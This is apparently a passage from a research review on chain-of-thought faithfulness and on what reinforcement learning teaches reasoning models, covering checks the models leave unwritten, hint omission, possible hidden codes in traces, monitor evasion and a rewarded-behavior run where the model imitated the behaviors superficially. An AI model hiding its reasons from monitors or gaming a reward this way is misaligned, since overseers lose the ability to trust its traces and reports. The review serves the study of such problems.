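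The 30 percent figure is only a rough guide to the size of this problem. It covers all traces, including any that mentioned the hint, and some of the drop could be due to shorter traces. It also comes from one model and one kind of hint.

The same paper shows that counts can carry information about a cause that traces almost never mention. In the experiment on job candidates, the resumes were identical except for names that suggested the candidate's gender and ethnicity. The model wrote some kinds of sentence more often for one group, and these differences tended to match the direction of the bias in its decisions. In a regression, which kinds of sentence appeared accounted on average for 77.5 percent of the effect of gender and ethnicity, though the result was statistically significant for only five of eight resumes. If some of those sentences simply state the decision, the figure is too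 high.

### Three failures and the claims they damage

A trace can be unfaithful in ways that a hint test doesn't detect. Three failures matter most for counting:

- **Omitted cause:** something influenced the answer, but the trace doesn't mention it.
- **Decorative step:** the trace contains a check or a change of plan that had little or no effect on the answer.
- **Silent check:** the model compared or tested something internally and wrote nothing about it.

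Inefficient reasoning is a separate matter. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, define faithfulness by comparing two kinds of dependence. One is logical, meaning which earlier steps a step needs as support. The other is statistical, meaning how much the earlier steps change the probability that the model writes it. Their score is:

unfaithful share = dependence on steps outside the logical support / total dependence on earlier steps

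By this definition, a trace that follows a dead end and then backtracks can be faithful, though less efficient, because the model depended on those steps while writing them. In their experiments, less faithful traces went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but faithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Their formula also takes the prompt as given, so a hint that acts directly on the answer needn't raise the score. A trace could therefore do well on this measure and still fail a hint test.

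The table shows how each failure affects the three claims that researchers make from counts.

| Claim | Omitted cause | Decorative step | Silent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior appears in the text | Still true, but the count may differ on prompts without that cause | Still true | Still true, but the count misses some of the model's checks |
| The step affects the answer | The measured effect may hold only when that cause is present | False for that step | Removing the written check may change nothing because the model also checks silently |
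| Training taught the behavior | Training may have changed how the model reacts to the cause | Training may have taught only the wording | Training may have changed only whether the model writes its checks down |

The claim about the text holds under all three failures because it doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. It fails only when a researcher treats the number of written checks as the number of checks the model made.

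Resampling can detect many decorative steps. It also partly addresses the problem of omitted causes, because the prompt is the same with and without the step. A hint in the prompt therefore can't create a false difference between the two sets of answers, but it can make real differences rarer, as the expert's opinion did in the forum experiment by Du and colleagues. A researcher who didn't know about that opinion might conclude that the model's reasoning rarely matters.

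Unwritten checks do the most to weaken the claim that training increases verification. If training only leads a model to write down checks that it used to make internally, even a judge that makes no errors will count more verification after training. Resampling the written checks wouldn't solve this, because it can't show how many checks the model made without writing them down.

### Working memory or explanation

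Some researchers think it is a mistake to read traces as accounts of reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that a trace is closer to working memory. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The board will contain whatever the person needs to continue, but it may leave out calculations the person did mentally, and its notes may not mean what an observer thinks they mean.

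They illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to produce 42, but that list doesn't explain how the program calculates 42. A second program could add 10 to each number before storing it and subtract 10 before using it. It would store 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 and still produce 42. They suggest that the model might similarly use "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something other than reconsideration.

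The missing calculations are a serious problem for counting because they include checks that the model doesn't write down. The hidden code is more speculative, since the Catalan example shows that such a code is possible but doesn't show that reasoning models use one. The rewording test by Lanham and colleagues is evidence against a hidden code, at least for an older model with short traces. Levy and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained on so much ordinary language may tend to use words in their ordinary sense.

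Counts of written behaviors can be useful even on the working-memory view. If a trace is the state from which the model continues, writing "wait" changes that state, and researchers can measure what happens next. The view mainly rules out treating "wait" as a report of what the model was doing internally.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. As Macar and colleagues summarize it, a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass through the network, so on a complex task it has to write down the goals and conclusions it needs later. A trace should therefore be more informative when the model can't do the task without it.

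Some evidence fits this argument. R1's written answers lagged far behind the probe's predictions on recall questions but not on graduate-level science questions. In the study by Lanham and colleagues, the model relied most on its trace for algebra problems, where the trace raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent. But it relied second most on its trace for a set of logic questions, where the trace raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent. A model can therefore rely heavily on a trace that barely improves its accuracy, so reliance alone doesn't show that the task required a trace.

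The argument also applies better to some behaviors than others. A model that abandons one long calculation for another will usually have to write out the new one, so backtracking on a hard problem should leave some sign even if the model never announces it. A successful check produces nothing that the model needs later, so the model can easily leave it out of the trace. Following a hint takes very little computation, so the model doesn't need to mention the hint even when the problem is hard. The trace can then contain every intermediate result but omit the reason for the answer.

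### When outsiders can't read the trace

Most of these experiments use open-weight models, because researchers can read their full traces and continue them from any point. Some developers show users only a summary of a trace, so outsiders can't resample the trace and can count only the behaviors included in the summary. If a trace contains six checks and they are summarized as "the model verified the result", the count is one. The count could also rise or fall if the developer later changed how it writes summaries, even if the model stayed the same.

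The final answer cannot substitute for the trace. Young used a keyword search to compare the two and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply naming only the option would follow the instructions.

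For models with private traces, outsiders must rely largely on the developers' own tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its frontier safety reports. Since two judges can differ by 20 points on the same DeepSeek-R1 traces, readers can't safely compare one developer's figure with another's.

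## Inferring what training has taught a model

If a model's reasoning traces contain more verification steps after training, the model may have learned to verify, or it may now verify more often or write out checks it used to do silently. Better accuracy doesn't show which happened, since a model can improve for reasons unrelated to verification. Comparing checkpoints doesn't always show it either, so some researchers add or remove a behavior before training and see what changes.

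### The four-habits experiments

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles using the same reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting added 0.1. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen began to write much longer responses and solve more puzzles. It finished at about 60 percent accuracy, and Llama finished at about 30 percent.

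Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Before training, Qwen also had higher rates of all four behaviors than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times its size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. But Qwen and Llama were pretrained on different data, and this or many other differences could have caused the gap.

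To isolate the habits, the team primed Llama by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown puzzles under instructions to use certain habits and avoid the others. Each set had 1,000 training examples. The team also made a version with only wrong solutions and two controls, one with empty traces and one with placeholder text. In a separate experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical documents instead.

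| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown afterward |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Solutions with all four habits | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Wrong solutions with all four habits | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty traces | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Math documents rich in the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
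| Math documents with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

Most surprisingly, Llama improved even when the example solutions were all wrong, so it can't have improved by copying correct answers. But a failed Countdown solution still contains a lot that is useful, including valid arithmetic and a series of combinations to try. The result shows that the examples didn't need to reach the right answer, but it doesn't show that the habits alone caused the improvement.

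The placeholder control has a related weakness. It rules out the possibility that Llama only needed more tokens, but placeholder text lacks arithmetic and attempts at the puzzle as well as the habits. Ordinary solutions of the same length, written without checking or backtracking, would have been a stronger control.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning written either as a conversation between several perspectives or as a monologue, then trained them on Countdown. The models fine-tuned on conversations improved faster, particularly early in training. Both kinds of text contain real reasoning, so the benefit must come from something in how the conversations proceed. But a conversation differs from a monologue in several ways, and learning faster early on is a weaker result than finishing with higher accuracy.

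The mathematical documents provide a better control than the placeholder text. Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model sort documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed the habits. The same model then rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. Both sets contained real mathematics in the same format, but only training on the set with the habits brought Llama level with Qwen.

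The team says the rewriting preserved what was in the source documents, but according to the appendix, they explicitly instructed the rewriting model to include thoughts containing the habits in the enriched set. Some of the habits may therefore have come from that model rather than from the web pages. The comparison between the two sets is still valid, but it is better evidence about the effect of adding habits to training data than about whether the habits were already there. In their own count, the team found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even in mathematical text.

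The experiments also can't show whether Llama would have improved after training on verification without backtracking, because every Countdown dataset that contained cognitive behaviors included backtracking, alone or combined with others.

When Claude's examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification in Llama and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Llama had learned all four habits from the examples before reinforcement learning began, so in this experiment reinforcement learning selected among existing habits rather than introducing new ones.

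The conclusion also depends on the choice of checkpoints, because Qwen later switched to silent checking, as an earlier section described. Someone who compared the base model with a mid-run checkpoint might conclude that training had taught verification, but if they compared the mid-run checkpoint with the final one, they might conclude that training had removed it.

### How rare a behavior can be at the start

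If reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that already appear in successful attempts, how common a behavior must be at the start depends on the amount of training. With 256 puzzles per step and four attempts at each, 250 steps produce 256,000 attempts. At a constant rate, a behavior that occurs in one attempt in 1,000 would appear about 256 times, which gives training something to reinforce. One that occurs in one attempt in 100,000 would appear only two or three times, and those attempts might all fail.

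A behavior can therefore look absent in a sample of a few hundred responses and still be common enough for training to find. This matters for *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which covered base models from several families and found very different patterns:

- In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses with verification or backtracking went from almost 0 to about 50 percent.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from low levels, without any priming.
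- Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B already showed the behaviors often, and their rates barely changed.
- Mistral-7B started low and stayed low.

The Mistral-Small result counts against a strong version of the claim that a model must have the habits before reinforcement learning, because the model had almost none of them and acquired them anyway. Even rare instances may have been enough, though, for the reason above. Longer responses can't explain a change of this size. If 1 percent of responses contained a check and the responses became four times as long, the share would rise only to about 4 percent.

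The Qwen models followed the opposite pattern, becoming more accurate with little change in how often they showed the behaviors. Average accuracy over six math benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 55.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.9 to 61.9 percent for the largest one. Training clearly taught these models something that the behavior counts don't identify.

In the same study, the team also fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions before reinforcement learning, which had the opposite effect from priming. Accuracy was higher at first but ended lower than without the fine-tuning. Enumeration, verification and backtracking also didn't become as common, and after longer fine-tuning, enumeration and verification declined late in the run. This fits the idea that a model's initial habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. But short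 solutions also teach a model to stop early, so the missing habits may not be the only reason it did worse.

### Reflection in base models

To test DeepSeek's claim that reflection arose spontaneously in R1-Zero, Liu and colleagues gave 500 math questions to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Its responses contained self-reflection, as did those of nearly all the base models they tested. In one response to a trigonometry problem, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha! I can use this".

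R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so DeepSeek's training increased reflection. It is less clear whether the added reflection helped. The team took each question on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to it, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

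This comparison is only weak evidence that reflection is useless. A model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly, so reflective responses could be less accurate even if reflection improved them. Liu and colleagues also point out that reflection might help the model explore during training without raising accuracy afterward.

Their tests of prompts have wider consequences, because they show how easily a researcher can underestimate a base model. The template around a question affects whether a base model tries to answer at all. DeepSeek-V3-Base rarely answered without a template and did so more often with the one from DeepSeek's report, which describes an assistant that thinks before responding. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the choice changes the apparent effect of reinforcement learning enormously:

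| Prompt given to the base model | Base accuracy on MATH-500 | Apparent gain, given 80.0% after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template | 0.0% | 80.0 points |
| Qwen's math template | 50.6% | 29.4 points |
| No template | 69.0% | 11.0 points |

The trained model used Qwen's template, so the like-for-like gain is 29.4 points. But the base model could already achieve most of that gain with a better prompt. Counts of behaviors have the same problem. If a base model responds to a question by writing more questions, it has no answer to verify, so training that only gets it to answer will seem to have taught verification.

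Liu and colleagues also found a reason for responses to grow that has nothing to do with reflection. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, as do several popular open-source versions of PPO. If two wrong attempts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens receive the same score, each token in the longer one gets only a quarter of the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and wrong answers tend to get longer. When they removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of the scores, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. A rise in checks per response may therefore be partly a side effect of the training formula.

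They also showed that a model's earlier training can increase its gains from reinforcement learning even when no one selects the training data for habits. Llama-3.2-3B reached 10.0 percent on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning. A version with additional pretraining on mathematical text reached 38.0 percent, and a version trained on math questions and answers rose from 0.6 percent before reinforcement learning to 50.0 percent after it. The mathematical text may have helped through useful habits it contained, or through knowledge and format. In the Stanford experiment, math documents with few of the habits did little to improve performance on Countdown, but that game requires much less mathematical knowledge than MATH-500.

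### Where "wait" comes from

A word is easier to track than a behavior. Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in 120 models and model versions, including each stage of Olmo 3. They gathered 18 zero-RL runs whose base models almost never used "wait", and its rate stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of them. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18 runs. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't replace "wait".

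By contrast, 13 of 14 models acquired the word when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces. The table gives examples of each route.

| Model and training stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, zero-RL | 0 | Below 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (the exception) | Below 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | Below 0.01 | 3.25 |
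| Olmo 3, mid-training | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| Olmo 3, released zero-RL recipe | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo, released zero-RL recipe | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, zero-RL recipe after seeding | 7.52 | 0 |

Olmo 3 began using the word during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. This timing is good evidence that the traces were the source, but the developers also changed other data at that stage. A firmer test would repeat mid-training without the traces.

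The exception is a model called General-Reasoner. Its base model wrote "wait" only once in 434,190 tokens, but the trained model used it regularly, mostly to introduce self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model because Qwen3's developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data in pretraining. The same recipe applied to the larger Qwen3-14B left the word below the threshold.

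When a base model already used the word, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the recipe. The released recipes for Olmo 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo made the word more common. The team then trained the Olmo 3 base model with their own version of GRPO, which left out the KL penalty commonly used to keep a model close to its starting version. After 400 steps, the word was slightly less common than in the base model, whereas the released recipe had made it about 1.58 times as common. A trial with a small KL penalty was inconclusive, so the missing penalty may not explain the difference.

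For the last row of the table, the team deliberately introduced the word by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait". They then applied their recipe. After 400 steps, the model wrote no "wait" in more than 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

Training also favored shorter responses, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward. This doesn't seem to explain the loss of "wait", since the word disappeared just as completely when the team raised the limit to 8,192 tokens. When they planted the neutral opener "Next," instead of "Wait", training reduced it to about 12 percent of its planted rate. The recipe therefore seems to remove planted openers in general, though it removed "wait" far more thoroughly.

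### How both sets of results can hold

Training removed the "wait" that Kou and colleagues planted, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford results, in which training strengthened planted backtracking and verification. A model can stop writing "wait" and still check its work. Kou and colleagues didn't count behaviors in this experiment, so we can't tell whether checking declined.

Mistral-Small-24B is the clearest case of a model showing behaviors without the words often used to detect them. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, GPT-4o found verification and backtracking in about half of the model's responses after zero-RL. Kou and colleagues tested the same released model and found that it almost never wrote "wait". In an example from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the trained model substitutes a solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and writes "let's try another possibility" before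 reaching the correct answer. A search for "wait" would miss both the verification and the backtracking in this response.

The two studies used different problem sets, and nobody checked GPT-4o's labels against independent human labels at each checkpoint. Such checks matter because a plausible judge can reverse a trend, as an earlier section showed. But even if GPT-4o exaggerated the increase, the printed example contains the behavior without the word.

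The tasks also differ in how much they require backtracking. Solving a Countdown problem usually takes several attempts at combining the numbers, so a model that can't abandon a bad combination will often fail. A capable model can solve many MATH-500 problems by working straight through. Backtracking therefore probably helps a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown more than it helps a specialized math model on MATH-500, and reinforcement learning preserves behaviors that increase reward.

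The models also differ before training. The finding that zero-RL runs succeed without "wait" comes mostly from Qwen2.5 models, several of which already verified and backtracked using different wording. Those models had the habits that Llama-3.2-3B lacked, so their success doesn't count against the Stanford claim. Base models that don't already write "wait" are also becoming harder to find. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write it about once or twice per 1,000 tokens, so a zero-RL run on one of them can't show whether reinforcement learning would have produced the word.

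The results suggest that most of the wording and many of the habits come from training data, while reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses them. The Stanford experiments are evidence that the habits helped cause Llama's improvement on Countdown, but they don't show that every model needs the same ones. The "wait" results also don't rule out that reinforcement learning sometimes teaches a behavior.

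### Designing a test of what training taught

These disagreements suggest what researchers need before they can credit training with a behavior. Suppose a team wants to claim that reinforcement learning taught a model to verify its answers in Countdown.

Researchers trying to infer what training taught a model would first measure the base model with the same prompt and sampling settings as the trained model, and again with the prompt that gives the base model its best performance. Published baselines can differ a lot. On MATH-500, *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that Mistral-Small-24B improved from 43.6 to 70.6 percent, a gain of 27 points. Kou and colleagues measured the same base and trained models at 21.4 and 75.8 percent, a gain of 54 points. The prompt can also hide a behavior. The standard prompt for one general-knowledge test includes several worked examples, and with that prompt even the trained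 Olmo 3 wrote "wait" only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens.

The team would then save several checkpoints, including one from just after the model had learned to follow the required format. Comparing later checkpoints with that one would separate learning to verify from learning to answer at all. The series of checkpoints would also show when a trend reverses. In the released Olmo 3 run, the frequency of "wait" peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900 and fell to 12.4 by the end.

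To find silent checks, they could use the structure of the game. A script can extract every combination the model calculates and compare it with the target. If the model reaches a wrong number and moves on to a new combination, it has rejected a candidate, whether or not it comments. The useful figure is:

rejection rate = wrong candidates the model abandons / all wrong candidates it reaches

If explicit remarks fall from five per response to one while the rejection rate stays at 95 percent, the model is announcing fewer of its checks but still acts as if it makes them. If the rejection rate also falls, and the model submits more wrong candidates as answers, it is checking less. This measure works for Countdown because each candidate has a known target value to match. A proof or an essay would need a different test, such as a planted error.

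An intervention is necessary because checkpoints alone show only that verification and accuracy changed together. The team could prime one copy of the model with solutions that contain verification and another with equally long solutions to the same puzzles that don't, then train both. They could also remove responses that contain verification from the training batches, so that reinforcement learning can't reward it, and see whether accuracy still rises. The team should train each version several times, because differences can arise by chance. Kou and colleagues note that the released checkpoints come from single runs, so their intervals cover variation in sampling but not in training.

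Finally, the team would test the model on tasks it wasn't trained on. A model that learned to check its result against a Countdown target may not check an algebra solution against the original equation. The team would also need to run the base model on the new tasks, since it might already verify its answers on them.

The table shows how much of this design three of the studies include.

| Requirement | Gandhi and colleagues | *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Kou and colleagues |
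|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows several checkpoints | Yes | Yes | For some runs |
| Looks for silent forms | Noticed them but didn't count them | Partly, through GPT-4o's labels | No, counts words only |
| Intervenes before reinforcement learning | Adds habits | Fine-tunes on short solutions | Plants a word |
| Tests other tasks | Countdown only | Harder math problems | Five other benchmarks |

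The choice of starting model can make the inference easier. *Apriel-Reasoner* uses a model with well-documented training data and no earlier reinforcement learning or preference tuning, in order to attribute later changes to the new training with more confidence. However, the starting model had already learned from reasoning traces, so its verification was not a new behavior.

Their reward also combined correctness with a penalty for responses that approached the length limit. The penalty was weaker for correct answers to hard problems. If two of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, for example, a long correct attempt received a quarter of the usual penalty. The fall in non-productive steps described earlier might therefore come from the length penalty and not from learning to reason better. Training a second copy without the penalty and labeling its traces would help separate the two explanations.

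### When the check is an action

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by searching the web, editing files or running code. It can verify its work by doing something, and it may write nothing about it. Consider an invented case in which a coding agent repairs a function before and after training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Let me make sure this works." | No comment |
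| Action | Submits the repair | Runs the tests, then submits |
| Checks in the text | 1 | 0 |
| Checks in the action log | 0 | 1 |

A judge that reads only the text would report that training had eliminated verification, but the log shows the reverse. The log is also better evidence than a trace because it records whether the tests ran.

A log of an agent running tests can't show that the agent used the results. The agent might run the tests because its instructions require it to, then submit its repair whatever the result. A researcher could check this by restoring the files to their state just before a test that passed and changing the reported result to a failure. If the agent then looks for a bug, the result affects what it does next. Researchers should also account for opportunity when they count tests, for example by reporting the share of edits that the agent tests before submitting,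 because an agent that makes 20 edits has more occasions to run a test than one that makes two.

The largest set of behavior counts for agents here comes from web search. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, studied agents that repeatedly write some reasoning and then search, summarize what they have found, or answer. They took 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered wrongly, and had Gemini models identify what the successful attempts did differently. They settled on four behaviors:

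- Information verification: confirming results across sources and citing evidence
- Authority evaluation: noticing conflicts and judging which source is more reliable
- Adaptive search: changing the search strategy in response to earlier results
- Error recovery: recognizing and correcting an earlier mistake

Because all the successful attempts came from one model and all the failures from another, this method may have identified Gemini's general habits rather than behaviors that lead to success. The training data statistics are a partial check because they compare a random sample of Gemini's attempts with a sample of its correct ones. They cover web tasks and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that contain the behavior.

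| Behavior | Web tasks: all attempts | Web tasks: correct only | Multi-hop: all attempts | Multi-hop: correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 71.7 | 85.7 | 93.0 | 94.9 |
| Authority evaluation | 42.2 | 52.2 | 29.8 | 25.8 |
| Adaptive search | 52.3 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| Error recovery | 36.2 | 28.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

On web tasks, verification and authority evaluation were more common in correct attempts than in incorrect ones. Adaptive search was about equally common in both, and error recovery was less common in correct attempts. An agent can recover only after making a mistake, and attempts with mistakes are more likely to fail, so this difference doesn't show that error recovery is harmful.

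The table also shows that the same model's behavior rates can differ widely between kinds of task. Error recovery appeared in 36.2 percent of web attempts but only 4.3 percent of multi-hop attempts. The web attempts were longer, averaging 4.6 steps compared with 2.5, but length explains only part of the gap. If each step had the same independent chance of containing a recovery, we would expect one in about 22 percent of the multi-hop attempts. Gemini probably also made fewer mistakes that it could recover from on the multi-hop questions.

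Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning alone. Its score on WebWalkerQA, one of three web benchmarks, rose from 15.3 to 26.1 percent, while most of the behaviors became less common. Error recovery fell from 39.7 to 11.2 percent of attempts. The team concludes that the model doesn't develop the behaviors by itself. But the model learned to write its actions in a valid format within about 20 steps, so it may have had fewer mistakes to correct. The judge looked for behaviors in the written reasoning, so it could also have missed cases where the agent consulted a second source without explaining why.

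Rewarding the behaviors directly made the counts much less useful. The team added 0.1 to the reward for each of the four behaviors that appeared in an attempt. Error recovery rose to 86.5 percent and information verification to 67.3 percent, but the model scored only 7.8 percent on GAIA, another web benchmark, compared with 16.3 percent when the team rewarded only correct answers. Judged by the counts alone, this run would have looked like the more successful one. The team believes that the model learned to imitate the behaviors superficially.

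Priming worked better, as it had for Countdown. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the same Qwen model on Gemini's attempts and varied how they chose the attempts. The table gives average scores on the three web benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

| Attempts used for fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Random | 18.4% |
| Correct answers only | 20.0% |
| All four behaviors | 22.3% |
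| All four behaviors, correct answers only | 23.6% |
| All four behaviors, wrong answers only | 23.5% |

The last two rows match, which repeats the Stanford result with wrong solutions on a very different task. However, the team's main comparison, between priming and no fine-tuning, exaggerates the role of the behaviors, because fine-tuning on random attempts from Gemini also produces more than half of the 8.4-point difference. Attempts with all four behaviors were also longer, averaging 6.8 steps against 4.6 for random ones, and the primed model searched more. Its gain may come partly from learning to keep searching, so a fairer comparison would use attempts of equal length with fewer of the behaviors.

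None of this shows whether a habit learned in one environment appears in another. Jin and colleagues built separate training sets for web tasks and multi-hop questions, but the agents used a search tool in both. *Apriel-Reasoner* included function calling among its five training domains, but those tasks ended after a single call, so the model never received a result that it could check. The reward depended only on whether the function name and arguments were valid.

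A researcher could test for transfer by training an agent to search and comparing how often it runs tests in a coding environment before and after that training. The definition of verification would have to fit both settings, for example "obtains independent evidence about a result before submitting it". An agent that had learned the general habit would run more tests. If it had learned only to open a second web page, its verification count would rise in search and stay the same in code.
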